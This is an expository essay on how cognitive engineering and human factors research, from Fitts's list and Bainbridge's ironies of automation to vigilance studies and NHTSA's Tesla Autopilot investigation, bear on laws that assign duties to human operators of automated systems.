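# Cognitive engineering as a basis for the law of autonomous systems, and what that law assumes about human operators

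## What cognitive engineering studies, and why the law needs an operator

Cognitive engineering is the study and design of work that people and machines share. It draws on psychology and engineering, and many practitioners call it cognitive systems engineering. It is part of human factors, a wider field that studies human abilities and limits in order to design equipment, tasks and organisations. Both fields matter to law because many rules for automated cars, aircraft, weapons and decision software depend on an operator, the person who uses, watches or takes over the machine. Operators include drivers, pilots, remote supervisors and officials who review a computer's recommendations. Some engineers and legal scholars, including Canellas and Haga (2020) in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that such rules rely on operators to do things that decades of research give little reason to expect of them.

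### Where the field came from

The International Ergonomics Association adopted an official definition of human factors, or ergonomics, in August 2000. The definition, as given in *What is ergonomics?*, a page from the European federation of ergonomics societies (FEES), covers both a science and a profession. The science studies how people interact with the other parts of a system. The profession applies the findings to design, to improve people's well-being and the performance of the whole system.

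For most of the early twentieth century, psychologists who worked for industry selected and trained people to suit existing machines. Military needs in the 1940s pushed them to fit machines to people instead. In May 1945 the US Army Air Forces set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field, Ohio, under Paul Fitts. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) collected a year of its staff's work. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) then brought together proposals from ten psychologists, including Fitts, for research on a future American air traffic control system. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, stated the new field's principle in his foreword: "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines."

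Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers began with displays and controls. They then modelled the operator and the machine together, as one loop of communication, decision and control. From about 1970 they turned to computers that help the operator decide or that carry out the operator's decisions.

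By then nuclear control rooms had become a main subject of study. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, but a panel light led the operators to think it had closed. They cut back cooling water that the reactor needed. Two founders of cognitive engineering worked in the nuclear field, Jens Rasmussen at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and David Woods at the research centre of the reactor maker Westinghouse.

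### Fitts's list

An operator in the control room of a chemical plant might keep the liquid in a large vessel at a set temperature by watching a gauge and adjusting a cooling valve. An engineer who wants to automate the plant has to decide which parts of her work the machine should take over, a decision specialists call function allocation. Fitts and his colleagues faced this decision for air traffic controllers, and in 1951 they listed what people and machines each did better.

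| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in what they see and hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
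| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

On this list, the machine controls the valve. Holding a temperature is repetitive and benefits from a quick, even response, and an automatic control system can control fifty other valves at the same time. The operator keeps the work that needs judgement, such as finding out why three gauges have begun to drift together. Some entries rested on measurements. In one set of flight tests that Fitts cited, experimenters disoriented blindfolded pilots and then showed them their instruments; the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

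De Winter and Dodou (2011) showed in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later, often to attack it. Critics objected that it leaves out fatigue, motivation, training and cost, and that it compares people with machines when in practice the two work together. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a description of what engineers do, which is to automate a function when a machine performs it better. That description holds up well, although people now outperform machines at fewer tasks. By 2011 computers already beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces.

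The list omits what happens to the person after the machine takes over its share of the work. Fitts and his colleagues discussed that elsewhere in the same report, in pages that few of their critics seem to have read. They thought that having a person stand by while a machine does the controlling was one of the worst arrangements for keeping anyone alert. They pointed out that a controller who has to step in during an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing shortly before it, and that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. They proposed the reverse, in which machines monitor people and block dangerous mistakes, much as railways had long relied mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. Viteles expected readers to dispute this proposal, and Fitts and his colleagues listed it as a hypothesis to test in power plants and at military lookout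 posts.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out the full argument three decades later in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people would expect. The chemical plant closely fits her step-by-step argument because she was writing mainly about industrial control rooms.

An engineer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable automates everything he can, and the operator's new job is made up of the tasks he could not work out how to automate. In the plant, the automatic system holds the temperature during normal running. The operator watches the system and, when something goes wrong, takes back control of the valve or calls someone more experienced.

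Manual skill then fades. Practised operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. When she takes control of the valve, she may set the temperature swinging and struggle to tell whether the fault or her own actions are causing the swings. Yet she takes over only when something is wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than ordinary running.

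The operator also loses her knowledge of how the plant behaves. People more easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace what operators learn by acting and seeing the result. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Cummings (2014) similarly argues in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown thousands of hours without any.

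Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond immediately to an alarm has no time to do this and has to decide with very little information.

Monitoring an automated plant is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, and someone must notice when the alarms fail. Requiring a written log helps little, because operators can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If the cooling system slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour, and the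 temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open and no further correction is possible. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator also has no obvious basis for overruling it.

The more reliable an automated system is, the harder the operator's remaining job becomes. If a control system fails only once every five years, the operator gets almost no practice at handling failures, so when one comes, her skills have faded and she has a poor understanding of the plant. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

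Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and how much a shutdown costs. Operators can control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

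Bainbridge's five-page paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and their results were mixed. In work by Ephrath and Young that she reported, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in a busier cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. The ironies undermine the belief that the people who remain after automation will be able to do whatever work is left, but they are not an argument against automation itself. Cummings thinks that machines should arguably take over routine flying, because they hold heading, height and speed for long periods far better than pilots can.

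### Supervisory control and the loop

Engineers call the operator's new work supervisory control. She sets the conditions, watches, and occasionally adjusts, while a computer runs the process through its own sensors and valves. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare her to a manager whose staff turn general instructions into detailed action and report back in summary. They break the work into a five-step cycle. In the plant, the operator plans a change of product, instructs the computer by entering a new target temperature, monitors the vessel as it heats, intervenes if the temperature runs past the target, and learns something for next time.

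The division of work between people and machines varies by industry. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in nuclear plants, automatic equipment triggers the main emergency safeguards, while people carry out the follow-up and handle the less threatening faults entirely. No supervisor can be aware of everything in such a system. She depends on what the computer displays, and how closely she checks it depends on how trustworthy it seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged in 1984 that researchers knew little about how best to share functions between people and computers, or how errors arise between them.

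Erik Hollnagel and David Woods responded in a 1983 paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*, by moving attention from the physical side of machine work to its cognitive side. They proposed studying person and machine as a single system that uses knowledge to pursue goals, which they came to call a joint cognitive system. If the vessel overheats, an investigator who thinks this way first asks whether the operator, computer, alarms and written procedures together could have kept the temperature under control, rather than whether the operator or the computer failed. A joint system can also perform very differently from what the strength of its parts would suggest. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, gives the example of two amateur chess players who were good at working with their computers and in 2005 won an online tournament against teams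 of grandmasters and a supercomputer.

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means the repeating cycle of measuring, comparing with a target and correcting. A person in the loop takes part in each decision. In the plant, the computer would propose a new valve setting and wait for the operator to approve it. A person on the loop watches and may step in. The computer would change the setting by itself, and the operator could override it. Scales called levels of automation make finer distinctions, ranking systems by how much the machine does. The labels describe a person's formal role, and Canellas and Haga warn that someone assigned to be in the loop can drop out of it in practice.

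### The jobs that rules give an operator

Legal duties and penalties fall on people and organisations. An automatic valve cannot hold a licence or pay a fine, so a legislator who wants someone to control a machine must place that duty on a person or company. Legislators also have a political reason to require an operator, because the public, as Bainbridge observed, will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. In five case studies, Jones found that lawmakers and courts responded to automation by simply inserting a person into the loop or removing one from it. Where they keep a person, the rules give that person one or more of five jobs.

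- Watch. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the categories of the industry standard SAE J3016. In a "Level 2" car, which steers and controls its own speed, the standard has the driver supervise the system at all times.
- Take over. Germany's Road Traffic Act obliges the driver of a highly automated car to resume control without delay when the system requests it.
- Check. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides, with some exceptions, that nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.
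- Understand. The same Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people who oversee them understand what the systems can and cannot do.
- Answer for the outcome. US federal aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, with no exception for flight on autopilot.

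## The proposal to build law on cognitive engineering

Since 2009, a small group of engineers and legal scholars has argued that lawmakers should consult research on how people work with machines before they give an operator any of these jobs. They disagree about whether this research can only correct the law's assumptions about operators or can also be used to decide what the law should require.

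### Duties for the people who deploy robots

The novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy, of Texas A&M University, and the cognitive engineer David Woods objected that journalists, philosophers and surgeons were treating these laws as a guide for real machines.

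Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. In law, Murphy and Woods pointed out, a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. They added that manufacturers still commonly blamed human error after accidents in which the machine had been running by itself. They proposed three replacements:

- People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people who work with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
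- A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to others and still satisfies the first two laws.

In practice, all three laws impose duties on designers and on the organisations that deploy robots. The last two are worded as commands to robots, but a robot cannot choose its own sensors or write its own handover procedure.

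As examples, Murphy and Woods said that a robot should carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, and that its owners should have a written safety plan. Designers know that a robot will lose radio contact at some point, even if they can't predict when, so they can't blame bad luck if they haven't planned for it. A robot can also respond to people without obeying them. For example, a hospital robot might acknowledge someone it passes in a corridor, and a robot should refuse an order from a person with no authority to give it.

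The law on self-protection draws most directly on research. Studies of cockpits and control rooms had found that "bumpy" transfers, in which control passes abruptly to someone unprepared for it, contribute to accidents. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to work out in advance which situations call for a transfer and who should receive control. Sometimes the machine should keep control, as with some aircraft software that overrides certain pilot commands because there is no time for a human to react.

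Part of their case against Asimov is out of date. They doubted that robots could follow spoken orders because computers were so poor at open-ended conversation, which is no longer true. Their argument about responsibility does not depend on that doubt.

### Laws that add or remove a person

Jones turned from robots to the law itself, and applied Bainbridge's argument about engineers to legislators and courts. A lawmaker who thinks only about what the machine can do, Jones argues, is liable to damage the very thing the law was meant to protect. Three of the five case studies concern rules that took a person out of the loop, or allowed one to be absent:

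- Railway couplers. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers on freight cars to protect the workers who joined them by hand.
- Searches. American courts have tended to find a "search" only when a human being sees the information. Jones argues that this encouraged mass collection of data by machines, while accepting that the courts have not settled the point.
- Red-light cameras. Fewer drivers run red lights where cameras operate, but drivers also brake differently there, and Jones cites growing evidence of more rear-end collisions.

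The other two cases concern rules that favour a human presence:

- Automated phone calls. American regulators restrict them more tightly than calls dialled by hand, although what people object to is an unwanted call of either kind.
- Automated decisions. A European directive of 1995 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Jones sees little sign that it protected them from error or bias, and worries that a way around the system will mostly help those who have always received favours.

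Jones does not present the five cases as a representative sample. The railway case is the best one for testing the argument because it is the only one with accident rates from before and after the law.

### The railway coupler

American freight cars once had link-and-pin couplings, known as the "man killer". A worker stood between two cars as they came together, guided the link into place with one hand, pulled that hand away before the cars met, and dropped in the pin with the other. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers instead. It also required handholds and enough power-braked cars for the engineer to control a train's speed without hand brakes, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*.

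Jones reports that in 1894 one railway employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways had complied, the figures were one in 357 and one in 19. The death rate had risen by a fifth and the injury rate by about 70 per cent. Jones blames Congress for automating a task without asking how workers dealt with the cars and with one another.

These rates cover railway accidents of every kind, including collisions and falls. The International Labour Office's 1920s study *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers* counted coupling accidents separately. Its totals for 1904 match Jones's later rates, so the rates can be split into coupling accidents and others. The table gives rates per thousand employees for years ending in June. The coupling rates for 1894 assume a workforce of about 775,000, the number that Jones's figures imply.

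| Per 1,000 employees | 1893 | 1894 | 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all accidents | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Deaths, coupling and uncoupling | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Injuries, all accidents | 36 | 30 | 52 |
| Injuries, coupling and uncoupling | 12.9 | 9.3 | 2.7 |

Coupling became much safer. It caused nearly a third of all injuries in 1894 and about a twentieth in 1904, so all of the increase came from other accidents. The economic historian Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, found the same pattern among trainmen, the group most exposed. Between 1895 and 1901 their death rate from coupling fell from 1.20 to 0.78 per thousand and their death rate from braking also fell, but deaths from all other causes rose from 2.8 to 4.5 per thousand. Aldrich regards the campaign for better brakes and couplers as the century's most successful effort to make American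 work safer.

The comparison also depends on the starting year. In 1894, a depression year, the railways employed about a tenth fewer people than the year before, and Aldrich notes that accidents tended to increase when business boomed. If the comparison starts in 1893, the year Congress passed the Act, the overall death rate falls by a tenth, but the injury rate still rises.

Better reporting may explain part of that rise. A law of March 1901, passed between Jones's two dates, required railways to send the federal government monthly accident reports. Injuries rose from 30 per thousand in 1894 to 38 in 1901 and 52 by 1904, so more than half of the increase came in the three years after the law. Reporting rules can strongly affect the count. When Congress widened the requirement in 1910, the newly included categories added 43,108 injuries to the next year's figures, a third of all injuries,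 and 486 deaths, or 13 per cent of all deaths.

Official counts disagreed even for a single year. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a chapter in a 1978 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives 3,053 deaths and 42,094 injuries for 1904, taken from the government's accident bulletins. That is one death for every 425 employees and one injury for every 31, almost the same as Jones's rates for 1894. The bulletins probably covered fewer kinds of accident than the 1894 figures did, so the rates may still have risen, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Fuller reporting is a weaker explanation for the extra deaths than for the extra injuries, because deaths are harder to overlook. It cannot explain the fall in coupling accidents, since it would have made them look more common.

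The figures do not support Jones's conclusion that automatic coupling led to more deaths and injuries. The Act reduced the danger it targeted, but other dangers grew. Couplers might have contributed indirectly, because they could hold longer and heavier trains together and railways also valued them for productivity. Jones does not argue this, and the totals are not enough to show whether it is true.

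A more modest version of the argument holds up better, and evidence from British railways supports it. They kept non-automatic couplings, yet in 1901 coupling killed British trainmen at almost the same rate as Americans, 0.74 per thousand against 0.78. The International Labour Office found that in the years before the First World War, Britain's rate across all railway employees was well below America's. Colonel Yorke, reporting to a British government committee in 1908, credited better lighting, better discipline and especially the shunting pole, which let workers couple goods wagons without stepping between them. A legislator who considered only the design of the coupler would have missed that remedy.

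American railway work eventually became much safer. Jones attributes this to a broader approach after 1910, which included accident investigation, inspections and company safety programmes, and reports that employee casualties fell by 75 per cent between 1920 and 1940. Aldrich gives more weight to money. A federal liability law of 1908 raised the typical cost of a worker's death to a railway from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and large companies quickly took an interest in safety. The law worked without any theory of how people and machines interact, by making companies pay and leaving them to find out what was hurting their workers.

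### Principles and questions for lawmakers

Jones's remedy is what some computing researchers call a policy knot, in which law, design and everyday use are worked out together. Jones thinks it unrealistic for regulators to fix a level of automation for every function, because so much depends on the setting, and too lenient to leave the matter to companies. The alternative is a set of general principles from which legislators could develop more specific laws, as they did with the Fair Information Practice Principles of the 1970s, which shaped much of privacy law. There are seven Fair Automation Practices Principles:

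1. Risk: assess the dangers to operators and to everyone else affected before deployment.
2. Transparency: let the operator understand what the system is doing and why.
3. Errors and limitations: make sure that failures are not silent, surprising or impossible to correct.
4. Diversity and discrimination: test the system with different kinds of users and look for discriminatory effects.
5. Sensitive situations: take particular care with private information, private places and vulnerable people.
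6. Man-machine comparison: find out what happens to people, and to wider social values, when a task moves between person and machine.
7. Predictability: keep a running inventory of what the system can and cannot be expected to do.

Some of this comes from engineering. In his 1991 guidelines for NASA on aircraft automation, Charles Billings wrote that automation should never fail silently. Jones added discrimination and private information because engineers had focused their guidelines on safe and effective performance and paid little attention to other values.

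The man-machine comparison is the most useful of the seven principles for the rules described earlier. Applied to the European right to a human decision, it would require someone to find out whether a human reviewer makes errors more or less likely in a given setting. Jones says the European rules never addressed this question. The principle on errors would affect the design of a self-driving car's alarms, which have to be sensitive enough to detect real faults without going off so often that drivers ignore them or switch them off. Neither principle gives a court a threshold to apply. Jones calls the set "likely incomplete and certainly underdeveloped" and offers it as a starting point for discussion among designers, users, lawyers and others.

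Two years later a group of engineers approached lawyers with a similar proposal, at the We Robot conference on law and robotics. Canellas, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Human-Automation Regulation*, wrote that cognitive engineers had a responsibility to support good governance, since they shape the technology, training and operations that lawyers try to regulate. Two of the six, Canellas and Haga, later wrote *Unsafe At Any Level*. The 2017 paper is organised around five questions:

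- Complexity: what makes systems of people and automation complex?
- Definitions: how should we define and classify them?
- Transparency: how much should operators and regulators be able to see, and how can designers achieve it?
- Accountability: how should we determine responsibility for what these systems do?
- Safety: how do they fail?

Canellas and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should be careful about what they assume, and that cognitive engineering can provide "a strong foundation" for legal and ethical regulation. Engineers can study how a system fails by examining accidents and running experiments, but they cannot settle who should be responsible with these methods.

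In *Have robot, will legislate*, a journalist's account of the conference, Grossman (2017) reports Canellas's observation that most American states place liability on the driver. Grossman notes that drivers cannot test a car's software for defects but might still deserve blame for ordering the car to drive through a blizzard. Research can help show what the driver could have known in each case, but whether the driver, the manufacturer or an insurer should pay depends partly on what people think is fair.

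### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers often call Fitts's list of human and machine strengths "MABA-MABA", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a mistake in lawmaking that they call the MABA-MABA trap. A legislator worries that an algorithm will do something badly, such as take account of unusual circumstances. People seem good at that, so the legislator requires a person to take part in the decision and expects the strengths of both.

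The reasoning fails because the person and the algorithm affect each other. A person added to an algorithmic decision may, like Bainbridge's plant operator, lack the practice or information needed to correct it, and the two together can make errors that neither would have made alone. Crootof and colleagues therefore ask legislators to regulate the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them, and to state what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine possible roles.

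The trap is narrower than Jones's irony, which also covers laws that remove a person. Jones uses the railway coupler law as a warning, but Crootof and colleagues list railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulation of combined human and machine systems has succeeded. They use the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act as their example of what to avoid.

The proposal could apply to many existing laws. According to a survey by Ben Green, more than forty government policies require human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions. Other laws have similar effects without mentioning automation. For example, liability rules can give an organisation a reason to keep a person involved in a decision or to remove them from it.

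Crootof, Kaminski and Price do not say whether people or algorithms should make any particular decision, partly because they disagree with one another. Price expects medical AI to do a lot of good and doubts that doctors will often improve on it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. All three can accept the same advice about regulating mixed systems because it applies only after a legislature has decided to have one.

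### What it means to ground law in research

A claim that cognitive engineering should "ground" the law can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of support.

The most modest proposal is that lawyers and engineers should share a vocabulary. At present they can use the same phrase for different people. Jones holds that there is always a human in the loop, because even an automatic lift needs a passenger to press the button and someone able to repair it. Crootof and colleagues reserve the phrase for an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, because regulators usually think of it that way, but they warn that this usage is misleading. If a statute required "a human in the loop" without defining the term, the lift passenger could satisfy it. All of these writers want clearer terms, and Canellas and colleagues make definitions one of their five questions.

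Research can also serve as evidence of what is foreseeable. In negligence cases, courts commonly ask whether a careful person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the harm. If decades of experiments show that people lose concentration when they monitor a reliable machine, a manufacturer whose design depends on unbroken attention will find it hard to argue that a lapse was unforeseeable. Murphy and Woods make this claim most forcefully, arguing that a designer who disregards the research on abrupt transfers of control violates an ethical obligation. Jones's principle of predictability and the 2017 paper's warning about assumptions support the same conclusion. According to Jones, American lawyers have called human factors experts to give such evidence since the 1970s, though judges have received them with varying enthusiasm.

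The most ambitious claim is that research should supply the content of a rule. Murphy and Woods come closest when they turn findings about bad handovers into a requirement for smooth ones, but their first law refers designers to "the highest legal and professional standards", which someone else has to set. Jones takes some principles from engineering and others from concerns about privacy and equality. Crootof and colleagues look to engineering for ways to make a mixed system work, but leave legislators to decide whether to have one. Canellas and colleagues' phrase "strong foundation" could also be read as a claim about content, but they add that lawyers, ethicists and technologists still have much work to do together.

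## The assumption that a person will keep watching

Under the SAE definition of Level 2 driver assistance, which Canellas and Haga reproduce, the driver supervises the system "at all times". She also does any driving the system does not do, steps in when safety requires it, and decides when to turn the system on or off. SAE says that its levels classify systems and impose no requirements, but manufacturers cite the driver's duty after crashes. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention to the road.

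### The clock test

Psychologists began to study this kind of watching during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In Mackworth's clock test, subjects watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies volume *Workload Transition*. Later experimenters found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least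 half of it comes in the first 15.

Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A legal duty to supervise is a stronger form of urging because it carries a penalty, but the radar observers also had strong motives, and their performance still declined.

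Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) concluded in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* that vigilance declines because watching takes effort that people cannot keep up. They were testing the view, held by some psychologists, that the decline is a kind of mindlessness, and they measured how much mental work and stress people reported during two types of vigilance task. If they are right, a driver who obeys an instruction to concentrate harder may tire sooner.

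A road offers more to look at than Mackworth's dial, and experiments with busier displays have given conflicting results. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although people still missed many signals. Klein and Feltmate warn against applying laboratory results directly to real settings. The experiments give good reason to doubt that drivers can supervise "at all times", but they do not justify writing a 30-minute limit into a traffic code.

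### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A driver who does nothing when the car begins to drift may not have noticed the drift, or may have noticed something and thought it too slight to act on. Since the early 1960s psychologists have used signal detection theory to separate these two explanations.

In the theory, every moment of watching supplies some evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies at random, even when all is well, so the amounts for ordinary moments and for real faults form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence the watcher requires before responding, measured from the midpoint between the curves.

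Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of real faults that the watcher reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of ordinary moments that she wrongly reports as faults:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
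|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 84% | 5% | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 74% | 3% | 2.52 | 0.62 |
| Later, looking away 12% of the time | 74% | 4.4% | 2.35 | 0.53 |

At the start, z(0.84) is 0.994 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.64 and c is 0.33. In the second row the driver misses ten more faults per hundred, but she can tell a fault from normal running almost as well as before. Mostly she has become more reluctant to respond. With her original sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, she would catch about 78 per cent of faults, so the stricter criterion accounts for roughly two-thirds of the loss.

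In the third row, the driver looks away 12 per cent of the time but performs exactly as she did at the start whenever she is looking. Her hit rate is the same as in the second row. When calculated with the formulas, her sensitivity appears lower and her criterion stricter, although neither has changed. Klein and Feltmate note that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a combined change in sensitivity and criterion.

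Psychologists have disagreed for sixty years about which change matters most. John Swets, one of the theory's developers, concluded in 1977 that watchers consistently adopt a stricter criterion and that their sensitivity often does not fall. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses could be an illusion. People in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hits, which looks like reduced sensitivity. A 2021 experiment designed to avoid this problem found evidence of a stricter criterion, reduced sensitivity and lapses. When other researchers applied its method to a larger set of data, they found lapses instead of reduced sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate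 expect no single explanation to cover every case.

Each explanation raises a different difficulty for a rule that only tells people to pay attention. A stricter criterion may be a sensible response to experience. In an analysis of 30 studies, Angus Craig found that people begin by overestimating how often signals will come and report fewer as they learn the true rate. A driver whose car has steered correctly for months has good reason to ignore a small wobble. The threat of a penalty might make her respond sooner, but she would also brake or seize the wheel more often when nothing was wrong, which is dangerous on a busy motorway. A penalty will do little about a lapse that she does not notice, and it cannot improve her eyesight. Designers have more options, because people detect signals more reliably when they are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds.

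### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Mackworth's subjects watched for signals themselves, whereas a driver with Level 2 assistance watches a machine that monitors the road, usually reliably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this arrangement with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. The subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch those it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some subjects and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

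After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, they did it very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. With other work to do, they seem to have turned their attention to the tasks that required it, and "complacency" may be too harsh a word for that. In principle, a driver using Level 2 assistance has only the monitoring task, but she may also have a phone, children in the back seat and a meeting to think about.

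The routine failed repeatedly in that experiment, so the subjects had some practice at catching it. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once, which is closer to the experience of someone with a reliable car. People were more likely to catch a failure that came near the beginning of a half-hour session than one that came near the end, both on a simple monitoring task and on a complex one performed alongside other work. People who had only the complex monitoring task did equally well early and late. A driver's chance of catching a rare failure may therefore depend on what else she is doing as well as on how long she has been watching.

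The same laboratory found a remedy that doesn't depend on the watcher's willpower. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had the automation hand its task back to the person for a while and then resume it. People monitored better as a result, whether the handback followed a set plan or depended on their performance. A regulator could in principle require cars to return the steering to the driver at intervals on an easy stretch of road, but this would need testing in traffic because drivers could make errors at each handback.

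### Autopilot and the duty to supervise

In June 2022 NHTSA expanded an investigation into crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. According to the agency's findings, reported by The Drive (2022), the drivers in eleven of these crashes had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. A sensor that checks only for hands on the wheel would not have flagged any of them. Nine of the cars had given no attention alert before the final minute, and four gave none at all.

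The agency's closing report, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash had no bearing on the inquiry. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or lessen it.
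- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

At least 13 fatal crashes involved what the agency called foreseeable misuse by the driver. The agency blamed a mismatch between the confidence Autopilot encouraged, by being easy to switch on and doing much of the driving, and its weak means of keeping the driver engaged. The 211 frontal collisions are the clearest evidence of failed supervision. The report does not compare crashes with miles driven, so it cannot show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

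Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it began a voluntary recall of 2,031,220 cars. In its recall notice, Tesla conceded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that changed the warnings and, as Teslarati reported, eventually suspended the automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it. By January 2026 all but about 24,000 of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

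Installing the update did not necessarily fix the problem. On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part, according to Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had by then reported at least 20 crashes in updated cars, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing the distance driven. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA also asked how the company had used the science of human behaviour in designing Autopilot, the Associated Press (2024) reported.

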